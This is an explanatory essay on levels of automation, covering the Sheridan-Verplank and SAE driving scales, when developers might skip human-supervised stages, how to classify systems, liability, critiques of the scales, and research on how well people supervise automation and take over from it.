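# Levels of automation and whether to skip the human-supervised stages

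## What levels of automation are and what skipping one means

*Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (National Academies, 2020) defines a level of automation as the level of human versus computer control over a given task. Engineers have drawn up scales of these levels, from full human control to full machine control, for undersea machines, ships and cars. Most of the scales have supervised stages in the middle, in which the machine does the task while a person watches it, approves its actions or takes over when it cannot continue. Some developers go through these stages one at a time, because a machine with no supervisor has nobody to catch its errors. Others try to skip them, because a person with little to do may supervise badly.

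A carmaker whose software can steer, brake and accelerate in motorway traffic can build three kinds of car. The first drives while its owner watches the road the whole time and corrects whatever the software misses. The second lets its owner look away until an alert tells him to take the wheel. The third has no driver and runs as a taxi in a district where the software can handle everything, including its own breakdowns. The three cars may share most of their sensors and much of their code, but the person inside has very different responsibilities in each. The company does not have to build them in that order.

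### The ten levels of 1978

The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that carries sensors and motors into a place that is hard for people to reach, while a human operates it from somewhere else. The jobs they considered were underwater search, the recovery of objects and manipulation, such as taking a nut off a bolt. A computer could take over some of this work, and they needed a way to describe how much.

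Their scale has ten levels. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, later grouped Sheridan's levels into four broader grades. The list below paraphrases the Bureau's version, which the National Academies reprint.

1. The computer offers no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
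4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if he asks.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer makes all the decisions and acts without regard to the person.

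The steps are not equal in size. Up to level 4 the computer is an adviser, and nothing happens unless the person does it. The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks. The person sees the suggestion and can stop it at both levels, but if the operator has dozed off, the arm stays still at level 5 and moves at level 6 once the time for a veto runs out. From level 7 upwards the operator learns of an action only afterwards, if at all, so his supervision cannot prevent an error in that action, though it can correct the next error.

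Within a few years, researchers were studying the human role in these arrangements as a subject of its own. A chapter on supervisory control in the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes how automation had created, over the previous 15 years, a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### The six levels of driving

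Driving has a separate scale, with six levels from 0 to 5. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), first issued in 2014 and most recently revised in September 2026. The levels divide up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, noticing what is on the road and responding to it. The table combines SAE's descriptions with the plainer ones in *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

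| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person; the system gives only warnings or momentary help | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, with continuous help in steering or speed | Person | Person |
| 2 | Person, with continuous help in steering and speed | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, under defined conditions | System | Person, after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
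| 4 | System, under defined conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, in all conditions in which people can drive | System | System |

A Level 2 car steers and brakes itself, but NHTSA still holds the person "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", and SAE classifies the feature as driver support. The person still has to watch the road and judge what to do.

A level describes a division of labour and carries no promise of quality. SAE International states that its document is not a safety standard, so a bad Level 4 system is still Level 4. The level also belongs to whichever feature is switched on, and one car can operate at Level 4 on a motorway and at Level 2 in the streets beyond it. (Researchers dispute whether scales of this kind are sound at all.)

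The operational domain, which SAE calls the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the system to work. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, an explainer from August 2026, lists geography, road types and weather as typical limits. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and they are Level 4 because they do so only within such limits. If the company adds a city or learns to handle snow, the domain grows but the level stays the same. A Level 5 car would have no such limits. The person in the car is a passenger at both levels, so going from Level 4 to Level 5 doesn't change what he has to do.

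The fallback is the person or system that must bring the task to a safe state when the automation cannot continue. On the road, this state is called a minimal risk condition and is usually a stop somewhere out of the way. Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback requirements. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself when there is an empty shoulder beside it, but Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, a European reference entry that draws on the SAE text, explains that this does not raise it to Level 4. A Level 4 system must reach the safe state every time the need arises inside its domain. A system that can do so only on some roads still needs a person for the others.

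A takeover happens when control passes from the machine to a person during operation. The driver may start it by grabbing the wheel, or the system may issue an alert, which SAE calls a request to intervene, because it has a fault or is about to leave its domain.

### Watching and being on call

Levels 2 and 3 are adjacent in the middle of the scale, but the driver's jobs at the two levels have little in common. At Level 2 the driver's role is to detect and respond to objects and events on the road, while at Level 3 it is to detect and respond to alerts from the car. This description comes from *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, in which Tellis summarises for Ford the results of a joint project on driving automation. Six carmakers (Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen's American arm) began the project in November 2013, and its final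 report entered the US government's public docket in December 2016.

Tellis works through one example at each level. A car is driving itself along a straight road in a traffic jam when debris falls from a truck ahead, which puts the situation outside the operational domain.

At Level 2, the system does not have to recognise the debris and may drive straight at it. The driver is responsible for spotting it, and the carmaker must avoid a design that encourages the driver to stop looking.

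At Level 3 the system must detect that it is reaching the edge of its domain early enough for a driver who was not watching to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. The system keeps driving for a limited time after it alerts the driver.

At Level 4 the system must find a safe place to stop and get there. Its designers must also consider that a handover could be the more dangerous option. At Levels 2 and 3 the driver's input always has priority over the automation, but a Level 4 system must reject a request to switch off if that would put the car in a hazardous state.

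*Level of Driving Automation*, by the legal consultancy Simmons Wavelength, sets out the duties of what SAE calls the fallback-ready user. This person must stay receptive to a request to intervene, respond in good time, and notice relevant failures in the vehicle itself. After taking over, he must determine whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. So he may ignore the road but cannot sleep, and when the alert comes he has to handle the hard part of the drive with no time to prepare.

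Tellis acknowledges that an interface that brings back a driver who has stopped watching "requires invention". According to the same presentation, Level 3 needs the same sensing as Levels 4 and 5, except that a Level 3 system does not have to find a safe place to stop. If that is right, a company that can build a car that truly meets Level 3 has already done most of the perception work for Level 4. The person in the Level 3 car then does what the system cannot, which is to find a safe place to stop and reach it even after a failure. Automating that may not be a small task. The carmakers' project developed preliminary tests only for Level 2 and concluded that the possibilities at Level 3 and above were virtually unlimited and beyond its scope.

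Level 2 makes the driver responsible for anything the software misses. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, a car in assisted-driving mode hit the back of a broken-down semi-trailer on a Jiangxi expressway in October 2025, killing a family of three. The car failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named his over-reliance on the system and his distraction as the primary causes. That finding follows almost automatically from the driver's responsibility at Level 2, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary owners can supervise the system for hours at a time.

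China's government has since put the boundary between the two jobs into law. It issued a mandatory standard for Level 2, which takes effect in January 2027, and another for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect that July. City News Service reports that under the new rules, carmakers bear some of the legal responsibility once a car operates at Level 3. Sellers had been advertising cars as "L2.9", a level that doesn't exist, and buyers could easily have concluded that they barely needed to supervise the car.

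### Two meanings of skipping

Saying that a company skipped the supervised levels can mean either of two things, and arguments about skipping go wrong when people confuse them.

User supervision is supervision by the customer or ordinary operator of a finished product. The owner of a Level 2 car, for example, supervises it on every trip. Test supervision is supervision by trained staff of a system still in development. A company developing driverless taxis may put an employee behind the wheel of each prototype for years, with instructions to brake or steer whenever the software errs, and never sell a car that needs its owner to do the same. That company has skipped user supervision but not test supervision.

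Under SAE International's rules, a level depends on the role the design gives each party, regardless of what that party actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops looking at the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. By the same reasoning, a prototype designed to run without a driver does not drop to Level 2 just because an employee is sitting in it. The employee is there to protect other people while the design is unproven, and the makers plan to remove him eventually.

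A company chooses its test staff, trains them, limits their shifts and can dismiss them for looking at a phone. It can also halt the whole test fleet the same evening if something goes wrong. A carmaker has almost none of these powers over its customers, who did not buy the car to supervise it. Evidence that owners supervise badly is therefore a reason not to sell a product that depends on their supervision. It is a much weaker reason to drop supervision during testing, although trained staff get bored too.

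Some companies deliberately blur the line. A carmaker can sell a Level 2 system, collect data from its customers' driving and promise that a later software update will make the car driverless. The data may greatly help development, but this is still user supervision, because each car currently depends on an untrained owner paying attention.

Driverless fleets still use remote assistants, staff in another place who help a vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published guidance on how to train, qualify and assess these workers for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, which also covers interface design and the workers' well-being (AVSC, 2026). A remote assistant is not the fallback in the SAE sense, since the vehicle has to reach a safe state without help. Still, when a service is said to run with no human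 involvement, it is worth asking whether remote assistants support it.

### What there is to decide

Someone responsible for a system has to decide whether to use a supervised stage, when to leave it, and when to return to it. Each decision can differ between user supervision and test supervision.

Whether to use a supervised stage depends on the person as much as on the machine. Level 2 is a reasonable product if owners can keep watching, and Level 3 is reasonable if they can take over in time. If they can do neither, no one is effectively supervising the system, and the options are a lower level that gives the person enough to do or a higher level that doesn't need a supervisor.

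Deciding when to end the supervised stage is harder than it looks, because a supervised system's safety record reflects both the software and the person supervising it. A thousand trips without a crash may mean that the software drives well or that the employee behind the wheel braked at the right moments, and only the software's contribution remains once the employee is gone.

Demotion means returning a system to a level with more human control, as carmakers have done by withdrawing Level 3 features. It is easiest while the human operators and their controls are still in place. A robotaxi company that has kept its test staff can put them back behind the wheel within days, but one that has dismissed them and ordered vehicles without steering wheels can only shrink the operational domain or stop the service.

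## Classifying a system: which scale to use and how to place a system on it

Anyone deciding whether to keep a supervised stage first needs to know what the supervisor does, which a single number can hide. A ship's autopilot holds a heading that the helmsman has chosen. A satellite navigation unit finds the car's position, compares routes and recommends one, but the driver does all the steering. Each machine does perhaps half of a job, so both could be given the same number, even though the helmsman still makes the decisions and the driver is mostly left with the handling.

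### Four functions with four grades

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions and grades each one separately on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. The 1978 scale, which Sheridan co-wrote, mostly concerns who decides and who acts. The 2000 model adds the two functions that come before a decision.

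- Information acquisition is gathering data. A radar measures the distance to the car ahead.
- Information analysis is working out what the data mean. The gap is closing too fast.
- Decision and action selection is choosing a response. Braking is safer here than changing lanes.
- Action implementation is carrying out the response. The brakes come on.

A system can have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. The table gives illustrative grades for four kinds of car equipment. These grades do not come from the 2000 paper.

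| Equipment | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cruise control | Low: reads only the car's own speed | Low | Low: the driver picks the speed | High for speed, none for steering |
| Satellite navigation | High | High | Middle: recommends a route that the driver can ignore | None |
| Collision warning | High | High | Low: the driver chooses the response | None |
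| Hands-free motorway system | High, with gaps | High, with gaps | High | High |

The driver of the hands-free system also has to gather and analyse all the information himself, even though the system looks almost fully automatic. He can find what the system has missed only by watching the road.

Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model to help people choose levels of automation as well as describe them. They judge a proposed level mainly by how it affects the performance of the person who remains, since automation changes people's work rather than just removing some of it. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action are secondary tests.

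The four grades help anyone who hopes to remove a supervisor identify what that supervisor contributes. If test staff mostly brake for objects that the sensors missed, the weakness is in acquisition. If the sensors registered the object but the software chose a bad manoeuvre, better cameras won't help. But none of the four functions covers what happens after the automation fails, so a car that can park itself after a fault may have the same grades as one that needs its driver to take over.

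### The decision questions for driving

The driving scale deals with failure directly. Tellis presents a flow chart that the six carmakers drew up for designers. The designer answers its five questions in order and stops at the first answer that gives a level.

1. Does the feature continuously control steering or speed in response to objects or events? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both? If not, it is Level 1.
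3. Must the driver supervise it during normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, it is Level 3.
5. Is its scope of operation limited? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

The word "continuously" in question 1 excludes systems that intervene only for a moment. For this reason, SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance off the scale. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a specialist review of the driving scale and its critics, mistakenly classes lane keeping assistance as Level 1. It describes a system that keeps the car centred in its lane, which is Level 1 if it does so continuously, whereas lane keeping assistance only nudges a drifting car.

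SAE words question 3 differently, asking whether the system detects and responds to objects and events. For a Level 2 car the answer is no, even if it brakes for lorries and recognises traffic lights, because the driver has to catch whatever the car misses.

Question 4 is why the system alerts its user. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, separates features whose user must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety", which fits Level 3, from those whose user must do so "in order to reach your destination", which fits Level 4. Suppose a motorway system alerts its sleeping passenger before the last exit and, if he doesn't wake, safely stops the car by itself. That system is Level 4, because sleeping through the alert only delays him.

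A classification should also give the operational domain alongside the level, a pair that SAE calls a usage specification. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

### Three products

The table applies the questions to a hands-free motorway system whose driver must watch the road, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, and a robotaxi with an employee in the passenger seat.

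| Question | Hands-free system | Drive Pilot | Robotaxi with employee | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control of steering or speed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Watching it drive |
| Control of both? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Watching it drive |
| Supervision in normal operation? | Yes: **Level 2** | No | No, if the finished service has no supervisor | The maker's design and its instructions to the user |
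| Reliance on a person after a failure? | – | Yes: **Level 3** | No, if the car always reaches safety itself | The fallback design and the duties of remote staff |
| Limited scope? | – | – | Yes: **Level 4** | The definition of the operational domain |

BMW's Motorway Assistant is a hands-free system. According to a 2026 article by S&P Global, a market analyst, it drives at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms the move with their gaze. It is Level 2 because the driver has to supervise it, and it would be Level 2 at any speed. Being hands-free doesn't affect the level, since none of the five questions mentions hands.

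Drive Pilot is much more limited. According to S&P Global, it works only on approved German motorways in good weather, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. Within those limits, the driver may look away until the car alerts him. If he does not respond, a Level 3 car may be able to stop in its lane with the hazard lights on as a last resort. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it when classifying a system. A car stopped in a live motorway lane has not reached the safe state that Level 4 requires.

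The robotaxi is harder to place because we can infer very little from where the employee sits. If he is there only to supervise testing, the car remains a Level 4 design. If the company plans to keep him permanently, the level depends on his duties. The system is Level 2 if he must watch the road and catch what the software misses, and Level 3 if he need only respond to alerts. Helping passengers with their luggage has no effect on the level. Having a stop button does not make him a driver, since SAE allows for vehicles in which any passenger can demand a stop.

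Remote staff can also change a system's level. A vehicle that sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3 under SAE's rules, even if nobody is on board. An investigator would therefore want the control room staff's job description, to see whether they only give advice or must also take over the steering.

Most of this evidence is in documents. SAE holds that no set of tests can conclusively identify a feature's level, because the level reflects the roles the manufacturer intended for the feature and its user. The carmakers' project proposed that the manufacturer complete a document for each system, describing the system and stating its level, safety principles and use cases. A regulator can compare this document with the owner's manual, the advertising and the staffing of the control room. If the manual calls for constant attention but an advertisement shows the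 user reading, the company has given contradictory answers to question 3.

### Who is legally responsible

SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", so a system's level does not determine who pays after a crash. But lawmakers have used the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 to divide responsibility. UN Regulation 171, which covers advanced Level 2 systems, allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the car initiates, but keeps the driver responsible and requires the car to monitor them constantly.

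S&P Global states that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. This is an analyst's summary, and the law is unlikely to be so simple. A Level 3 car can hand control to the driver during an emergency, and a court may have to decide who was responsible in the seconds between the alert and the moment the driver touched the wheel. At Level 4, the people on board are passengers with no duty to respond, so liability falls on the manufacturer or the service operator.

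Responsibility also depends on the country. Each state must adopt UN Regulation 157, the standard for Level 3 systems, into its own law before anyone may use such systems on its roads. S&P Global names Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have done so. Hands-free driving is a separate matter. According to the same article, mainland China prohibits it at Level 3 and in advanced Level 2 cars, while the United States never formally banned it.

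Even at Level 2, the manufacturer may be liable for a crash. Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California with Autopilot in use, and Tesla blamed his inattention. Canellas and Haga, two researchers on human-automation interaction, dispute that defence in *Unsafe At Any Level*, published in Communications of the ACM. They argue that a court could hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that type of accident and a precaution the designer had not taken. They think decades of research on human monitoring supply that link. This is an argument about what courts should conclude, not a ruling, but it means that labelling a car Level 2 may not protect its manufacturer from a lawsuit.

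### How classification goes wrong

The liability boundary gives carmakers a reason to improve their systems without leaving Level 2, and they advertise the improved systems as "Level 2+" or "L2++". S&P Global uses the label "Level 2+" and expects such systems to become the mainstream of driving automation by 2030. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for the scale, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus." The plus signs refer to the car's abilities, and the driver of an L2++ car has to supervise exactly as in any other Level 2 car. Buyers were confused well before these labels spread. A survey that Kim and colleagues cite found that 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale there.

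Another mistake is to grade a system by its best performance. An owner whose car has taken him to work fifty times without help will naturally judge it by those trips, but he still has to be ready for the trip it can't handle. SAE's rules reject even "partial Level 4" as a label for a very capable Level 3 feature.

SAE's rule of grading by design intent also causes a problem because it lets the manufacturer assign the level. A company can truthfully describe a test car as Level 4 while an employee prevents a crash every day, and newspaper readers will take "Level 4" to mean that the car needs no help. A safety decision should therefore record both the level the company is aiming for and the job people are doing in the car today.

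Many readers also treat the numbers as a ranking or a sequence to follow. SAE calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they name different arrangements and imply no ranking in merit, sophistication or order of deployment. Kim and colleagues observe that people still use them as a ranking. SAE has made this misreading easier by numbering the levels from 0 to 5 and by writing in the 2021 edition that its distinctions "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels", although in context that phrase refers to the logic of the definitions. The airport shuttles reached Level 4 without anyone first selling a Level 3 shuttle, and nothing in the definitions requires a carmaker to go through the levels in order.

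### Objections to the scales

Some critics doubt that levels of automation can be used to predict how operators will perform. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a journal issue that opened with a 2018 paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who questioned the evidence for models that use levels this way. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of this in a published response. They accepted that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they wrote of "a frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. They also agreed that researchers should turn from artificial laboratory situations to the problems that designers face.

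Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-function model, defends it as a framework for understanding how people deal with imperfect automation. He argues that automation that supplies information affects its users very differently from automation that decides or acts, and that this difference recurs across many applications. He and the model's critics may both be right, because a difference can hold on average and still fail to predict what the staff of a particular control room will do. Classification is therefore a sound way to record who is supposed to do what, but it doesn't replace testing whether they can do it.

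Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and other advocates of human-machine teamwork object to dividing a task between people and machines at all. They see the work of the two as interdependent, so that removing one piece alters the rest. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018) apply this view to driving in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*. At Level 2, the machine's assigned job of steering and braking overlaps with the person's job of detecting and responding to hazards, because a person responds to a hazard by steering or braking. Automation also creates new work, because the driver must monitor the system, respond to its messages and judge whether conditions suit it.

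Canellas and Haga call the result "leftover allocation", in which the designer automates whatever the technology permits and assumes the human will do the rest. They compare the Level 2 driver to a member of a two-person team whose partner has all the instructions. The team member knows only that he may have to finish the assignment without notice and that any failure will be his fault.

The usual reply is that the scales only describe systems. SAE says that its document imposes no requirements, and Canellas and Haga quote Sheridan's statement that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". That statement is only a partial defence, because in the same comments Sheridan gave the driving categories as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. He and his co-authors also presented their four-function model as "an objective basis for deciding which system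 functions should be automated", which comes close to a prescription. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an anniversary report on SAE's document, offers a better defence, which is that the scale began as shared technical vocabulary and grew to include the human roles. Still, the critics have a point about how people use the scale, because a team that sets out to "build a Level 2 car" has accepted the job left to the human before asking whether anyone can do it.

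Brad Templeton, a writer on robot cars, finds most of the levels useless. In *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful* (2016), he argued that Levels 2 and 3 were unsafe, that Level 5 was a distant prospect, and that a scheme with only one interesting category is not a taxonomy. He wanted engineers to classify the roads and conditions a vehicle can handle. He also denied that the levels are successive stages of development. In his view, many Level 2 designs, which come from driver assistance, cannot be developed to reach the far higher reliability, by orders of magnitude, that a car needs to drive empty. He considered only Levels 3 and 4 closely related.

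SAE can reply that it already disclaims any progression between levels and requires a domain to be stated with each level from 1 to 4. Wendling defended the scale as a convention that "could be other than it is", and said that without it people could not even have these arguments. Templeton expected Level 3 to be short-lived, and S&P Global now describes it as a niche. His dismissal of Level 2 has held up less well, because it is the kind of automation most buyers will meet, and a taxonomy without it would omit the cars whose drivers most need to understand their role.

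### Alternatives

Several groups have tried fewer categories. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute both use three: assisted, automated and autonomous driving. In the German version, the driver is responsible in assisted mode, must take over on request in automated mode, and has nothing to do in autonomous mode. The European MEDIATOR project went further and merged Levels 3 and 4. This gives the public one less distinction to learn, but drivers need that distinction to know whether they may fall asleep.

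Seppelt and her colleagues at MIT's AgeLab, working with Consumer Reports, reduced the choice to two words. A person is "driving" if the design expects a driver in the driver's seat and "riding" if the vehicle can operate without one. They chose these categories after an online survey in July 2018, in which 292 car owners read descriptions of six types of automation and ticked the tasks they would still have to perform. Some saw SAE's terms and others saw plainer ones the researchers had devised. The average score was 2.77 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The best of the plainer terms beat SAE's on two of the six types, did worse on two and made no significant difference on the others.

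The respondents were in their early sixties on average and were recruited through notices and university websites, so they may not resemble car buyers in general. The survey also did not test the words "driving" and "riding". It is therefore stronger evidence that six categories confuse people than that two would help them. With two categories, Drive Pilot would count as driving, which is cautious but hides the feature its buyers paid for, being able to stop watching the road in certain conditions.

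The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to placing automation on a single scale, because more automation then always means less human control. He uses two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and a design can score high on both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture, sees the result and can change the settings. An airbag is highly automated but gives people no control, because it must deploy before anyone could decide. The two axes can also describe arrangements that SAE's levels describe poorly, such as a car and driver steering together, each able to detect the other's corrections through the wheel.

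It is less helpful for a supervised car. A Level 2 driver can override the system at any moment, which looks like high control, but only has that control while paying attention. Unlike the photographer, who can retake a picture, the driver may also be unable to undo a mistake.

Kim and colleagues reviewed the literature, held a workshop with seven specialists, and concluded that it is hard to propose a taxonomy clearly better than SAE's. For a decision about supervision, SAE's questions are still the most useful place to start, because they establish whether a person must watch, wait for an alert or do nothing. The four-function grades then show which parts of the system's work that person is compensating for. Customers only need to be told plainly whether they are driving. Clinical software and AI agents have their own scales, but the same questions about watching and fallback apply to them.

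## Testing whether a person can supervise the system

Makers of Level 2 cars assume that an owner can watch the road for hours while the car drives, and makers of Level 3 cars assume that an owner can look up from emails and deal with a motorway emergency. Developers can test both assumptions before anyone buys the car.

### Why watching is harder than doing

Engineers often automate a job because they consider the human operator slow and unreliable, but then leave the same operator to check the machine's work and take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the consequences, mainly for industrial plants run from a control room. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable,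 and has little basis for doing so if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job.

Citing research on vigilance from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply directly to drivers, since much more happens on a road than on a control panel. But a Level 2 driver is watching for software mistakes, which are rare in a good car.

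A supervisor can also lose what psychologists call situation awareness. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes this as perceiving the relevant things in the environment, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A driver with good situation awareness sees the turned front wheel of a parked car, realises that it may pull out and gets ready to brake. This awareness takes time to build. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over, whereas a driver who takes over in an emergency has only seconds.

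Automation can make this worse by hiding a fault. If a controller keeps correcting for a growing problem, the readings look normal until the problem is too big to correct. Software that steered against a slow puncture, for example, would keep the car straight, and the driver might feel nothing. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Supervisors can also forget which functions are switched on, so a driver may think red-light detection is on when it's off.

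Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss its errors, because the machine is usually right. A supervisor may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or may follow bad advice, as can clinicians who read scans with AI. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, imagines a car advertised by its maker as able to stop at stop signs. If the car stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it has stopped at 999 in a row, the driver is unlikely to be ready when it drives through the thousandth. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because a driver whose car never stops at lights knows to brake for them.

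De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which automated driving improved situation awareness, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. This is probably because drivers who don't have to steer have more attention to give the road, though they can just as easily give it to their phones.

### Laboratory experiments

Researchers can measure these effects by letting people get used to a machine and then making it fail. In a navigation task automated with an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the program failed. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

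In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a simulated control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option. After a failure, people did worse if the computer had been carrying out the chosen options for them.

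They also found that people had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected the option, though performance barely improved. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either generated them alone. Whether keeping a person involved helps therefore depends on which part of the task the person keeps.

In 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, people tended to perform better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to do the task by hand. The rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in normal running and −0.34 after a failure, where +1 would mean that performance consistently rose as automation increased and −1 that it consistently fell. At no middle level did people get the benefit without doing somewhat worse after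 a failure.

The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that went from automating the analysis of information to automating the choice of action. The correlations were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure, although not all six experiments measured the effects of a failure. A Level 2 car, unlike a collision warning, chooses and carries out most driving actions, so it belongs with the systems whose users did worst after a failure.

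These correlations use only rankings, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt predictions from such experiments because they hold that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. The experiments give good reason to expect trouble in a particular car or control room, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much.

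### Studies of drivers

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, compared manual with Level 2 driving across 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. They report effects in standard units, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Effect of switching on Level 2 | Size |
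|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more |
| Mental workload | No significant difference |
| Side tasks such as texting, in simulators | 0.76 more |
| Side tasks such as texting, on real roads | 0.11 more, not statistically significant |

On average, Level 2 drivers work about as hard as before but look at the road less. The result for glances is the most reliable. It did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it. They did find signs of bias in the results for workload and side tasks, and the large simulator effect for side tasks comes from only three samples.

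The road result for side tasks may also be too reassuring. An experimenter was in the car in most of the road studies, which would encourage many people to put their phones away. In two of the studies, drivers who already had experience with Level 2 systems did more side tasks with the system on, so long-time owners may supervise worse than first-time volunteers.

Most research on Level 3 has measured how quickly a driver can take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took over faster on average when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alert was a sound or a vibration rather than only visual. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, while age had no consistent effect.

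But a quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the same meta-analysis for the observation that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly and perform better. A carmaker could therefore record fast takeovers by testing people in emergencies, when they have little time.

Average takeover times can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread were highly correlated, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to produce more very slow ones. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, caution that individual drivers may take much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. If a car gives its driver ten seconds, safety depends on how many drivers need longer, even if the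 average is three. Martens and Zhang also stress that they studied how long drivers took to take over and not how well they did it. A driver who takes the wheel within two seconds can still swerve into a lorry.

Researchers use simulators for much of this work because they can't stage real collisions. A simulator works well for comparing two alerts, since both groups of drivers face the same artificial conditions. It is much worse for estimating how many failures owners will miss on real roads. Some participants take risks because a simulated crash can't hurt them, while others are unusually alert because they expect the experimenter to surprise them. An hour or two in a simulator also can't reproduce the trust an owner builds over months of uneventful driving.

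### How a better machine can bring no gain

The harm that gets past a supervisor depends on how often the machine fails and how many of the failures he misses:

harm per mile = failures per mile × share of failures missed

If a car fails once every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 0.1 per cent of those failures, one failure per million miles gets past him and does harm. Suppose engineers then make the software a hundred times more reliable, so that it fails once every 100,000 miles. The supervisor would see almost no failures, so he might stop expecting them and miss 10 per cent. One failure per million miles would still get past him, and the car would be no safer.

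The table extends the example. All its figures are illustrative.

| Miles per failure | Share missed | Harms per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 0.1 |

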